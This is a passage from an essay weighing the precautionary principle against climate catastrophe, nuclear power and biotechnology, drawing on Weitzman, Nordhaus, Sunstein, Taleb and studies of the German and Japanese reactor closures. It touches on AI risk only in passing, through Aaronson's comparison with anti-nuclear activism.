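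Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study the worst cases but think these already get too much attention. The highest-emissions scenarios make up about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, although many experts now consider them implausible. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. On a path that Burgess and his co-authors consider more realistic, the world warms by between 2.1°C and 3.5°C by 2100 and loses roughly 2% to 15% of its output. They add that income per person more than doubles in most countries even in the most pessimistic economic scenario.

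More recent emissions figures support the critics. In November 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure how well scientists have studied catastrophe. They have a point, since a study can use a very hot scenario to project wheat yields without examining whether hunger would lead countries to war. Forecasts of rising income don't rule out catastrophe either, because they come from scenarios that assume continued economic growth. But the critics are right that extreme warming is less likely on today's path than on the one many earlier studies used. The evidence supports a credible danger of global catastrophe, but the case for extinction is much weaker, and there is no reliable probability for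 either.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely outcomes can determine the result of the calculation, which would make the missing probability important. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved a result that he named the dismal theorem.

The proof concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. An extra unit is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. If consumption is *C*, with today's level set at 1, Weitzman values an extra unit at *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. He considers 2 a plausible value for η. At that value, people with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now, and people with a hundredth value it 10,000 times as much.

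Nobody knows how much future generations will consume. In thousands of papers, economists had assumed that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Under this assumption, as falls in consumption become more severe, their probability shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit of consumption grows, so the expected value of that unit is finite.

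In practice, people also have to estimate the width of the curve from a limited number of observations. Because their estimate may be wrong, they have to average over all the possible widths, which produces a curve with fat tails. Far from the centre, the probability of a fall of size *y* in the logarithm shrinks in proportion to *y*^−(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects what people knew beforehand. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially with *y*, which eventually outweighs any such decline in probability, so the average value is infinite however many observations people have.

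The table illustrates this with *n* + *k* = 20 and η = 2. It compares the probability of each fall with the probability of a fall to a tenth.

| Consumption falls to | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| a thousandth | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 million | 0.0003 |
| a ten-billionth | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 1 part in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | about 10¹⁴ |

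An economist who stopped at a thousandth would think it safe to ignore the rest. The expected loss of welfare is infinite because, when η is 2, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

People would die long before their consumption fell to a ten-billionth of today's level, so Weitzman set a floor, which he derived from how much people would pay to reduce the chance of civilisation's end. This makes the answer finite but highly sensitive to that price. In his example, a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5% chance of happening. If the price of survival is 1,000 times consumption per person, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. If it is 100 times, a typical estimate for a single human life, the same formula gives 33%.

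To show that the problem was real, Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited in 2007. They implied roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. After allowing for carbon dioxide and methane escaping from thawing soils, he estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but argued that economists who left such extremes out of their calculations had to justify doing so.

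### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose models had shaped the economics of climate change, thought the theorem depended on unusual assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft of his published reply, he objected to treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's formula without the floor, the world should spend $10 trillion on a system that could stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million.

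The argument also depends on how averse people are to risk. Nordhaus analysed a simpler version in which consumption itself has a fat tail, and found that the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if people are averse enough to risk. To estimate how fat the tail might be, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output dropped by more than half in about 1% of cases. From the shape of this record, he calculated that an infinite expected value would require η to be at least 4, twice Weitzman's figure.

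That test is less reassuring than it looks. A country that collapsed in 1990 could still trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed. Weitzman's own version also puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme falls far more likely.

Nordhaus had better grounds for doubting Weitzman's estimates of extreme warming. He pointed out that averaging the upper limits of 22 studies gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones and exaggerates the extremes. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity could hardly exceed 12°C. He argued that if warming has a firm upper limit, the tail of the distribution is no longer fat enough for Weitzman's theorem to apply. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, writing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much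 damage 10°C of warming would do.

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues later identified the utility functions that keep a cost-benefit analysis from failing in this way. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technical details. Nordhaus accepted that unlikely extremes can matter a great deal, but in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) he found no universal rule for when to abandon cost-benefit analysis.

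Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the choice of formula, but a finite answer still depends on guesses about damage that nobody has seen. The guesses about temperature have become less alarming. In 2015, Wagner and Weitzman's *Climate Shock* put the chance of eventual warming of 6°C at around 10%, but the IPCC has since narrowed its range for climate sensitivity and the outlook for emissions has improved. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern still object to Nordhaus's approach. They told The Intercept that climate change carries extreme risks and that nobody can pretend to know the probabilities.

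### Is there little to gain from emitting?

Gardiner argues that climate change meets his conditions for maximin. Because the climate system is complex, he says, nobody can reliably predict the size, timing or distribution of the harms, which may be catastrophic. He also thinks people would give up relatively little by avoiding them, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

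Sunstein finds this last claim implausible. Governments that followed maximin would spend enormous sums to cut emissions immediately. Energy prices would rise sharply, probably causing more unemployment and poverty, and each further cut might cost more than the one before. He doubts that a regulator could regard such losses as trivial.

Gardiner and Sunstein are describing different policies. Gardiner means stabilising emissions, which countries can do as old equipment wears out, while Sunstein means an immediate attempt to eliminate the worst case. The condition is easier to meet for a gradual change in a rich country than for a sudden one in a country where many homes have no electricity. The cost also changes with technology. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster wrote that sun, wind and water were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options" in energy policy. Sunstein quotes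 the remark as an example of how badly outdated such judgments can become, and the fall in the price of solar and wind power since then has strengthened Gardiner's case.

Sunstein accepts some climate precautions. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he supported precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs come immediately and the benefits come much later.

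### Correcting mistakes over decades

Climate change develops slowly, which should make mistakes easier to correct. Weitzman thought it left more room to learn and change course than a biotechnology disaster would. Governments have had decades of warning, and each year of measurements improves the forecasts.

The harm comes from the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and much of it stays there for centuries. Weitzman feared that much future warming was already unavoidable. More recent modelling suggests instead that temperatures would roughly stop rising once net emissions reached zero. They would not fall for centuries, however, so a government that waits until the damage is unbearable can prevent further warming but can't undo what has happened. Acting early can also be hard to reverse. If the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, countries will have spent heavily on equipment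 they did not need.

Some precautions would create serious dangers of their own. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but if a war or an economic collapse stopped the flights, the warming they had offset would return abruptly. Kemp and his co-authors note that spraying might therefore make the typical outcome better and the worst outcome worse. A maximin regulator could then reject it even if it would probably help.

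Fear can also lead governments into rash policies. Burgess and his co-authors note that exaggerated predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. Both examples are reasons to judge each measure separately, though neither is an argument against replacing a coal plant with a wind farm.

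### Precaution in climate law

Governments wrote precaution into climate law at the same 1992 conference that produced the Rio Declaration. Under Article 3.3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, countries "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. The rest of the article closely follows Principle 15 of the declaration on scientific uncertainty and cost-effectiveness. The article sets no limit on emissions, so a country can accept it and still argue for modest cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

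In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The opinion isn't binding, but it carries authority as a statement of existing law. The court found that every state must take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. It treated precaution as a guide to interpreting duties like this one, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state that delays preventive measures. The court had little need to rely on precaution for its main findings, because it accepted the IPCC's conclusion that human emissions are causing dangerous warming. Lawyers usually call action against an established danger "prevention" and reserve "precaution" for action against uncertain dangers.

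The Wingspread Statement's requirement that an activity's proponent prove it safe would be hard to apply to emissions, because people already burn fossil fuels for about four-fifths of the world's energy. A regulator can refuse to license a new chemical without much changing how people live, but a government that wants to cut emissions has to replace power stations, vehicles and furnaces that people use every day.

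## How far does it apply to nuclear energy?

Nuclear power can replace much of the coal and gas now burned for energy, so rejecting it out of caution may worsen climate change. A reactor splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine without releasing carbon dioxide. The hazard comes from the radioactive material that builds up in the fuel. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release some of that material, which the wind may carry over nearby towns and farms.

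### Reactors and weapons

There have been three major accidents at nuclear power stations. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities eventually resettled about 350,000 people. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling pumps, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. All three accidents were regional, and the rest of the world could send help.

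A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests on several continents. A power reactor, however, can't explode like a nuclear bomb. Its fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, while weapons typically use about 90%.

A country can use civilian nuclear equipment and training to make weapons. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and enriching it to 4% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. Used fuel also contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had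 worked for a contractor to a civilian enrichment company.

A government worried about the link between nuclear power and weapons would concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing, since a country can run power stations on imported fuel without doing either. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects such plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Closing power stations is a poor substitute because enrichment can continue without them, as it did at Gronau after Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

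Governments have also restricted civilian uses of nuclear explosives. Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (2023) points out that these explosives might have propelled spacecraft or redirected rivers, and credits the test-ban treaty of the 1960s with helping to keep such uses from becoming normal. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, one of which created a reservoir, but the practice ended decades ago. Restricting these explosives comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for maximin, because the worst outcome was a world full of nuclear explosives and people gave up very little to avoid it, far less than they give up by forgoing reactors.

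### Elster's argument and its weaknesses

Jon Elster, whose dismissal of solar and wind power now looks mistaken, made a maximin case against nuclear power in the same 1983 book, *Explaining Technical Change*. He relied on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, who had shown that a rational person who knows nothing about the probabilities should consider only the best and worst outcomes of each option. If two options have equally good best outcomes, the choice depends only on the worst ones. Elster concluded that people in this position should act "as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen".

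Such a tie is rare in energy policy, and Sunstein considers maximin close to trivial where one exists. Reactors may give a country reliable power with almost no air pollution, whereas burning coal pollutes the air even if everything goes well.

The probability of a major accident can also be roughly estimated. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), with three major accidents, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. With some 440 reactors in service, the same rate would produce a major accident about every fifteen years. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and newer designs may be safer, but a regulator can work with a range. Estimates of the expected cost of accidents at new reactors come to a few euros per megawatt-hour of electricity, a small part of its price.

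To apply Elster's rule, a regulator must also consider the worst case for whatever replaces the reactors. If coal replaces them, the worst case includes the climate catastrophes that worry Weitzman and Kemp, which are larger than any reactor accident. A regulator who applies maximin to both options might well choose the reactors.

Sunstein keeps the general idea of maximin but treats the dated example of nuclear power as a warning about applying it to particular cases. The example failed because Elster's conditions did not hold, and people could have noticed this in 1983. The record of accidents was shorter then, but doctors already knew that coal smoke killed people.

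Taleb and his co-authors reach the opposite verdict from Elster, though they defend a much stricter principle. In *The Precautionary Principle* they reason that researchers have studied meltdowns, radiation releases and waste extensively, and that the harm from local uses of nuclear energy is far from global in scale. They would therefore leave decisions about individual reactors to careful cost-benefit analysis by people the public trusts. They would still invoke precaution against nuclear energy "in large quantities", in case it carries an unseen risk, and they worry about waste that stays toxic for hundreds of thousands of years.

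The reservation about quantity is hard to apply because it comes with no figure. At the historical rate per reactor, ten times as many reactors would mean roughly ten times as many accidents, or one every year and a half. That would be dreadful, but separate regional accidents do not add up to ruin. A global disaster would require either the spread of nuclear weapons or something that made many reactors fail together, such as a war or a flaw in a widely used design. These risks are reasons to vary designs and guard enrichment plants as the industry grows. Waste lasts much longer than an accident, but it stays in a known place unless something carries it away, so a leak would also harm one region first.

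### How strict reactor regulation works

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds or operates a reactor. Traditionally, it applies first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, though a newer procedure combines the two. The company has to show in advance how the reactor would behave if pipes broke, pumps stopped or an earthquake struck. This puts the burden of proof on the company, much as the Wingspread Statement demanded. Some people want governments to license advanced AI in a similar way.

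Engineers then rely on several layers of defence, so that no single failure releases much radiation. A metal tube seals each column of fuel pellets, a thick steel vessel surrounds the fuel, and in most designs a reinforced concrete building encloses the vessel. Backup pumps and generators take over if the main ones fail, and emergency plans cover evacuation if all these layers fail. This protection depends on the layers failing independently. At Fukushima, one earthquake cut the grid connection and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators.

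Regulators also must set limits for small doses of radiation, whose effects are very hard to measure. They use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. A common estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. The American limit for a member of the public is a thousandth of a sievert a year from a licensed facility, on top of natural radiation. Under the model, a single dose of that size carries a one in 20,000 chance of fatal cancer. If a million people received it, 50 would be expected to die, but no survey could detect those deaths among the roughly 200,000 people who would die of cancer anyway.

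The model is therefore an extrapolation from higher doses, such as those received by survivors of the atomic bombs. Taleb and his co-authors believe the harm rises faster than the dose, so small exposures do proportionately less damage than large ones. If they are right, the linear model overstates the danger from a small leak that reaches many people.

For about fifty years, American operators have had to keep radiation exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the dose limits. The word "reasonably" allows for cost. In 1975 the NRC adopted a design rule for the equipment that limits routine releases from reactors. The rule required further equipment if this would reduce the exposure of people nearby for less than $1,000 per person-rem, where 100 person-rems equal one sievert of total dose across a population. At the usual estimate of risk, this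 is about $2 million for each death prevented. ALARA therefore includes a cost-benefit test on paper, but the formula leaves out the delays an operator may face when arguing over what is reasonable.

### American reforms in 2026

The United States is now loosening these rules. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and specifically to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a schedule last updated in March 2026, lists 28 rule changes, some of them complete, ranging from licensing very small reactors to disposing of waste. A final rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), has made licensing hearings more flexible since 15 May.

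On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the existing dose limits for workers and the public. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the proposal as potentially the biggest revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The NRC would replace ALARA with what it calls a graded approach (McDermott, 2026), under which operators would have to take stricter measures as workers' doses approached the limits. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, expects little change at existing reactors but thinks clearer rules could help companies design new ones faster.

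Despite the promise of unchanged limits, the NRC also wants to raise the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive gases and liquids that plants discharge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the proposal abandons ALARA but keeps the linear model, the science behind it.

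A regulator can consistently keep the model while dropping ALARA, the duty to reduce doses below the limits where reasonable. The model implies that each reduction in dose prevents some harm, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on the reduction. It is harder to know whether operators will keep reducing doses below the limits once nobody requires it. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, Brumfiel (2026) reported in late August that the NRC was preparing to do the same, and officials had planned to issue the final rules in November.

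### What abandoning reactors cost Germany and Japan

The clearest evidence on the downsides of caution comes from countries that switched off working reactors. After Fukushima, Germany sped up its nuclear phase-out, closing ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the effects in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of how German power plants responded to demand, fuel prices and other conditions, then used it to predict how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated the phase-out's effect by comparing this prediction with what actually happened.

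Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 version of the paper, Jarvis and his co-authors estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 put the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. Both versions found that the cost far exceeded any plausible saving from fewer accidents and less waste. At 1,100 deaths a year, the phase-out would kill as many people in less than four years as the United Nations agencies expected Chernobyl to kill among those most exposed.

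The estimate depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. If abandoning nuclear power won political support for building wind and solar farms faster, the cost was lower than estimated. But if the reactors had stayed open, those farms could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that higher electricity prices caused a different kind of harm in Japan. Within about fourteen months of the Fukushima accident, every reactor in the country had stopped, and utilities imported expensive fossil fuels to replace them. Electricity prices rose by up to 38%, with larger increases in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Their paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), uses these regional differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use and how many more people died in very cold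 weather as a result.

They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,500. They compared their figure with 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation. Later official counts for Fukushima prefecture put evacuation deaths at about 2,300, well above the estimate for the 21 cities but about half the national estimate. Neither estimate includes deaths from dirtier air.

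The evacuation deaths were partly a result of caution. Many of the dead were old or ill people whom the authorities had rushed out of hospitals and nursing homes. Some evacuation was necessary, but some patients would have been safer staying where they were.

Comparisons across energy sources support the same conclusion. Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data has combined estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

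| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima but counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. Some critics of nuclear power have estimated that Chernobyl will eventually kill as many as 60,000 people. That toll would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.7, still only a quarter of the rate for gas. The hydropower figure comes mostly from the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam, which killed about 171,000 people but led few governments to give up dams.

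### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

It is harder to estimate how many reactors strict rules prevented than to measure the cost of closing a working one. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation for most of the rise in American construction costs. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he wrote that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41% and the piping by 50%. Builders often had to change half-finished plants, and he calculated that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant after adjusting for inflation.

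Cohen blamed regulation for some problems that probably had other causes as well. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the rise in American construction costs. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Workers at recent projects also got far less done per hour than the industry had expected. Regulation may have contributed to these problems by causing delays and redesigns, so the breakdown doesn't show exactly how much of the increase it caused.

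Other countries offer a rough comparison. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States after the late 1960s, rose more slowly in France and fell in South Korea, where the same companies repeatedly built similar reactors. Strict safety rules are therefore compatible with falling costs, at least when the rules and designs stay stable. American utilities also had reasons besides regulation to stop building. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders before the accident at Three Mile Island.

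### Aaronson's warning

Aaronson writes that activists in the 1970s and 1980s tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy, on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. In his view, they created the conditions for today's climate crisis while feeling certain that they were saving humanity. He offers this as a reason to doubt people who are equally sure that AI must be stopped. When he wrote in February 2023, ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had caused no deaths.

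Aaronson is right that the anti-nuclear activists' caution harmed people, but he blames the activists too much. Utilities had financial reasons to abandon reactors, and electricity is only one source of emissions. He also admits that the judgment could change again, for example if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age. He concludes that nobody should trust a detailed forecast very far, including forecasts of AI utopia as well as doom.

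The nuclear record shows that caution can kill more people than the hazard it guards against, especially when officials examine one technology and ignore its replacement. But that conclusion depends on the worst accidents being regional. Suppose Germany's ten reactors had also carried some chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. If that chance had been greater than about one in seven million a year, closing them would have saved more lives, on average, than the 1,100 lost to air pollution. Closing them would then have been reasonable even if the reactors had run for decades without an accident.

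Aaronson concedes that if someone thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "then nothing else is relevant", and Alexander's reply in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* starts from the same possibility. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction at around 2%, more than a hundred thousand times the break-even figure for the imaginary German reactors. He still favoured going ahead "with extreme caution", because he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. His case for AI therefore depends on that second estimate, and the history of nuclear power provides no evidence for or against it.

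## How far does it apply to biotechnology?

Radioactive material can drift a long way from a damaged reactor, but it can't multiply the way organisms can. A single escaped bacterium might have descendants on every continent, and nobody could collect them all. Biotechnology, the deliberate alteration of organisms for human use, can therefore come much closer than nuclear power to the spreading, permanent harm that Taleb and his co-authors call ruin.

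The five tests give different results for genetically modified crops, laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

| Test | Modified crops | More dangerous pathogens | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible route to ruin? | Nobody has described one | To a global catastrophe, less clearly to extinction | Yes, though untested |
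| Probability known? | Long record of safe use | Experts disagree widely | No |
| Errors correctable? | Usually | Only before the pathogen spreads | Probably not |
| Benefits given up | Better harvests and nutrition | Disputed help with vaccines | Few |
| Dangers of caution | Malnutrition, more insecticide | Less preparation for natural outbreaks | Few, if related research continues |

### Could modified crops cause ruin?

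Genetic engineers add genes to a crop, or change the ones it has, to give it a useful trait. The most common traits let the plant survive a weedkiller or make a protein that kills caterpillars. Taleb and colleagues want much stricter limits on such crops than on individual nuclear reactors. Pollen can carry the new genes to wild relatives, and nobody can then remove them. Nearly everyone also eats the crops. By 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified.

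Taleb and his co-authors argue that genetic engineering differs from ordinary breeding. When a traditional farmer bred a harmful plant, they argue, it died out locally before it could spread. A seed company, by contrast, can put a new gene into much of a country's harvest before long experience has tested it. They do not predict a particular disaster and think precaution doesn't require such a prediction, because complex systems can fail in ways that no experiment would reveal.

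Biologists have tested the claim that these crops spread uncontrollably. For *Transgenic crops in natural habitats* (2001), Michael Crawley and colleagues planted modified and conventional oilseed rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in twelve habitats and followed them for ten years. The modified plants never invaded more ground or lasted longer than the conventional ones, and every population except some potatoes died out within four years. Crops compete poorly in the wild because farmers breed them for large harvests on weeded, fertilised land. The result covers only the traits in the trial, and others, such as drought tolerance, might help a plant more in the wild. Some modified plants have established themselves outside farms. A weedkiller-resistant lawn grass spread from trial fields in Oregon in 2003 and still grows wild there, where it is a nuisance to farmers who have to clear irrigation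 ditches.

The Daily Maverick opinion column *Why Nassim Taleb's anti-GMO position is nonsense* adds that engineers usually change one or a few genes whose purpose they know, while conventional breeding changes many at random. The columnist asks why farmers would not drop a bad modified variety as they would a bad conventional one. Taleb and his co-authors can fairly answer that farmers have less time to notice a fault when a variety covers most of a country within a few years. But conventional seed can spread just as fast. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the hybrid seed shared a vulnerable trait that breeders had introduced without genetic engineering. Seed companies replaced the vulnerable seed within a couple of years. The danger came from planting similar seed everywhere, which a ban on genetic engineering would not prevent.

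Taleb and his co-authors are right that genes can spread and that nobody can recall them. But they never explain how the spread of a gene would cause the food supply to collapse, and without that step their argument rules out far too much. By the same reasoning, Europeans should not have planted potatoes, which brought tens of thousands of unfamiliar genes to a new continent.

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) is the most thorough review of the evidence. A committee of the US National Academies examined more than 900 publications and found no sign that eating these crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. It compared patterns of disease in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and saw no difference that it could attribute to the food. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops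 had damaged the environment, though weeds and insects had evolved resistance, which was a serious problem for farmers. Some promoters had promised that the crops would make American yields grow faster, but the committee found no clear evidence that they had. Twenty years of consumption without detected harm can't rule out a rare disaster, but it makes the danger to health much less plausible than it was in 1995.

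### The cost of delaying modified crops

Advocates of these crops often say that they could prevent hunger. Taleb and his co-authors call this argument a deceitful strategy, like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They point out that the United States uses over 40% of its maize for ethanol, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. But a government can both stop subsidising ethanol and approve a better crop, and the comparison with Russian roulette holds only if the crops have been shown to be dangerous.

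The best-known case is Golden Rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of the vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within twelve months. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had already lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay. Regulation probably caused only part of this loss. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argue that the rice was not ready, since early versions contained little of the nutrient and later ones yielded poorly in trials. Vitamin capsules and fortified food can also help, as Taleb and his co-authors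 say.

Aubergines allow a cleaner comparison, because India halted the release of a caterpillar-resistant variety in 2010 and neighbouring Bangladesh approved the same technology in 2013. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, farmers who received the modified seed harvested about 50% more than the others and spent much less on pesticide. Indian farmers missed those gains and continued to spray their crops.

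The European Union has been among the most cautious regulators, and it is now relaxing its rules for some plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that its 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covers plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. A plant with one such change therefore faced stricter rules than a plant bred with radiation, which makes thousands of random changes but remained exempt because of its long safety record.

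On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a new regulation on edited plants. It divides them into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have verified them. Plants with larger changes stay under the old rules, as do all plants edited to be resistant to weedkillers or poisonous to insects. According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that the regulation offers no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

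### From the 1974 moratorium to Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, long before anyone sold a modified crop. They had learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

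In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. University researchers are generally thought to have complied.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They ended the general pause and matched the precautions to the suspected danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned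 these recommendations into rules for everyone it funded.

Scientists then investigated whether their fears were justified. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium could not easily become an epidemic pathogen, since it had lost much of its ability to live in people. Experiments on mice showed that a virus's DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, so the caution seems to have done patients little harm.

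Critics faulted the process because the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and because the people who lived near the laboratories had almost no say. But it worked well as a way to handle an uncertain danger, because the restrictions gave researchers time to collect the evidence that later justified lifting them.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

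The dispute over pathogens has lasted longer because the danger is better established. In 1977 an influenza strain reappeared that was almost identical to one from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Supporters said such work would help governments recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Critics replied that researchers could learn nearly as much from safer experiments, and that one accident could start a pandemic. Specialists' estimates of the chance of an accident causing a pandemic differ enormously.

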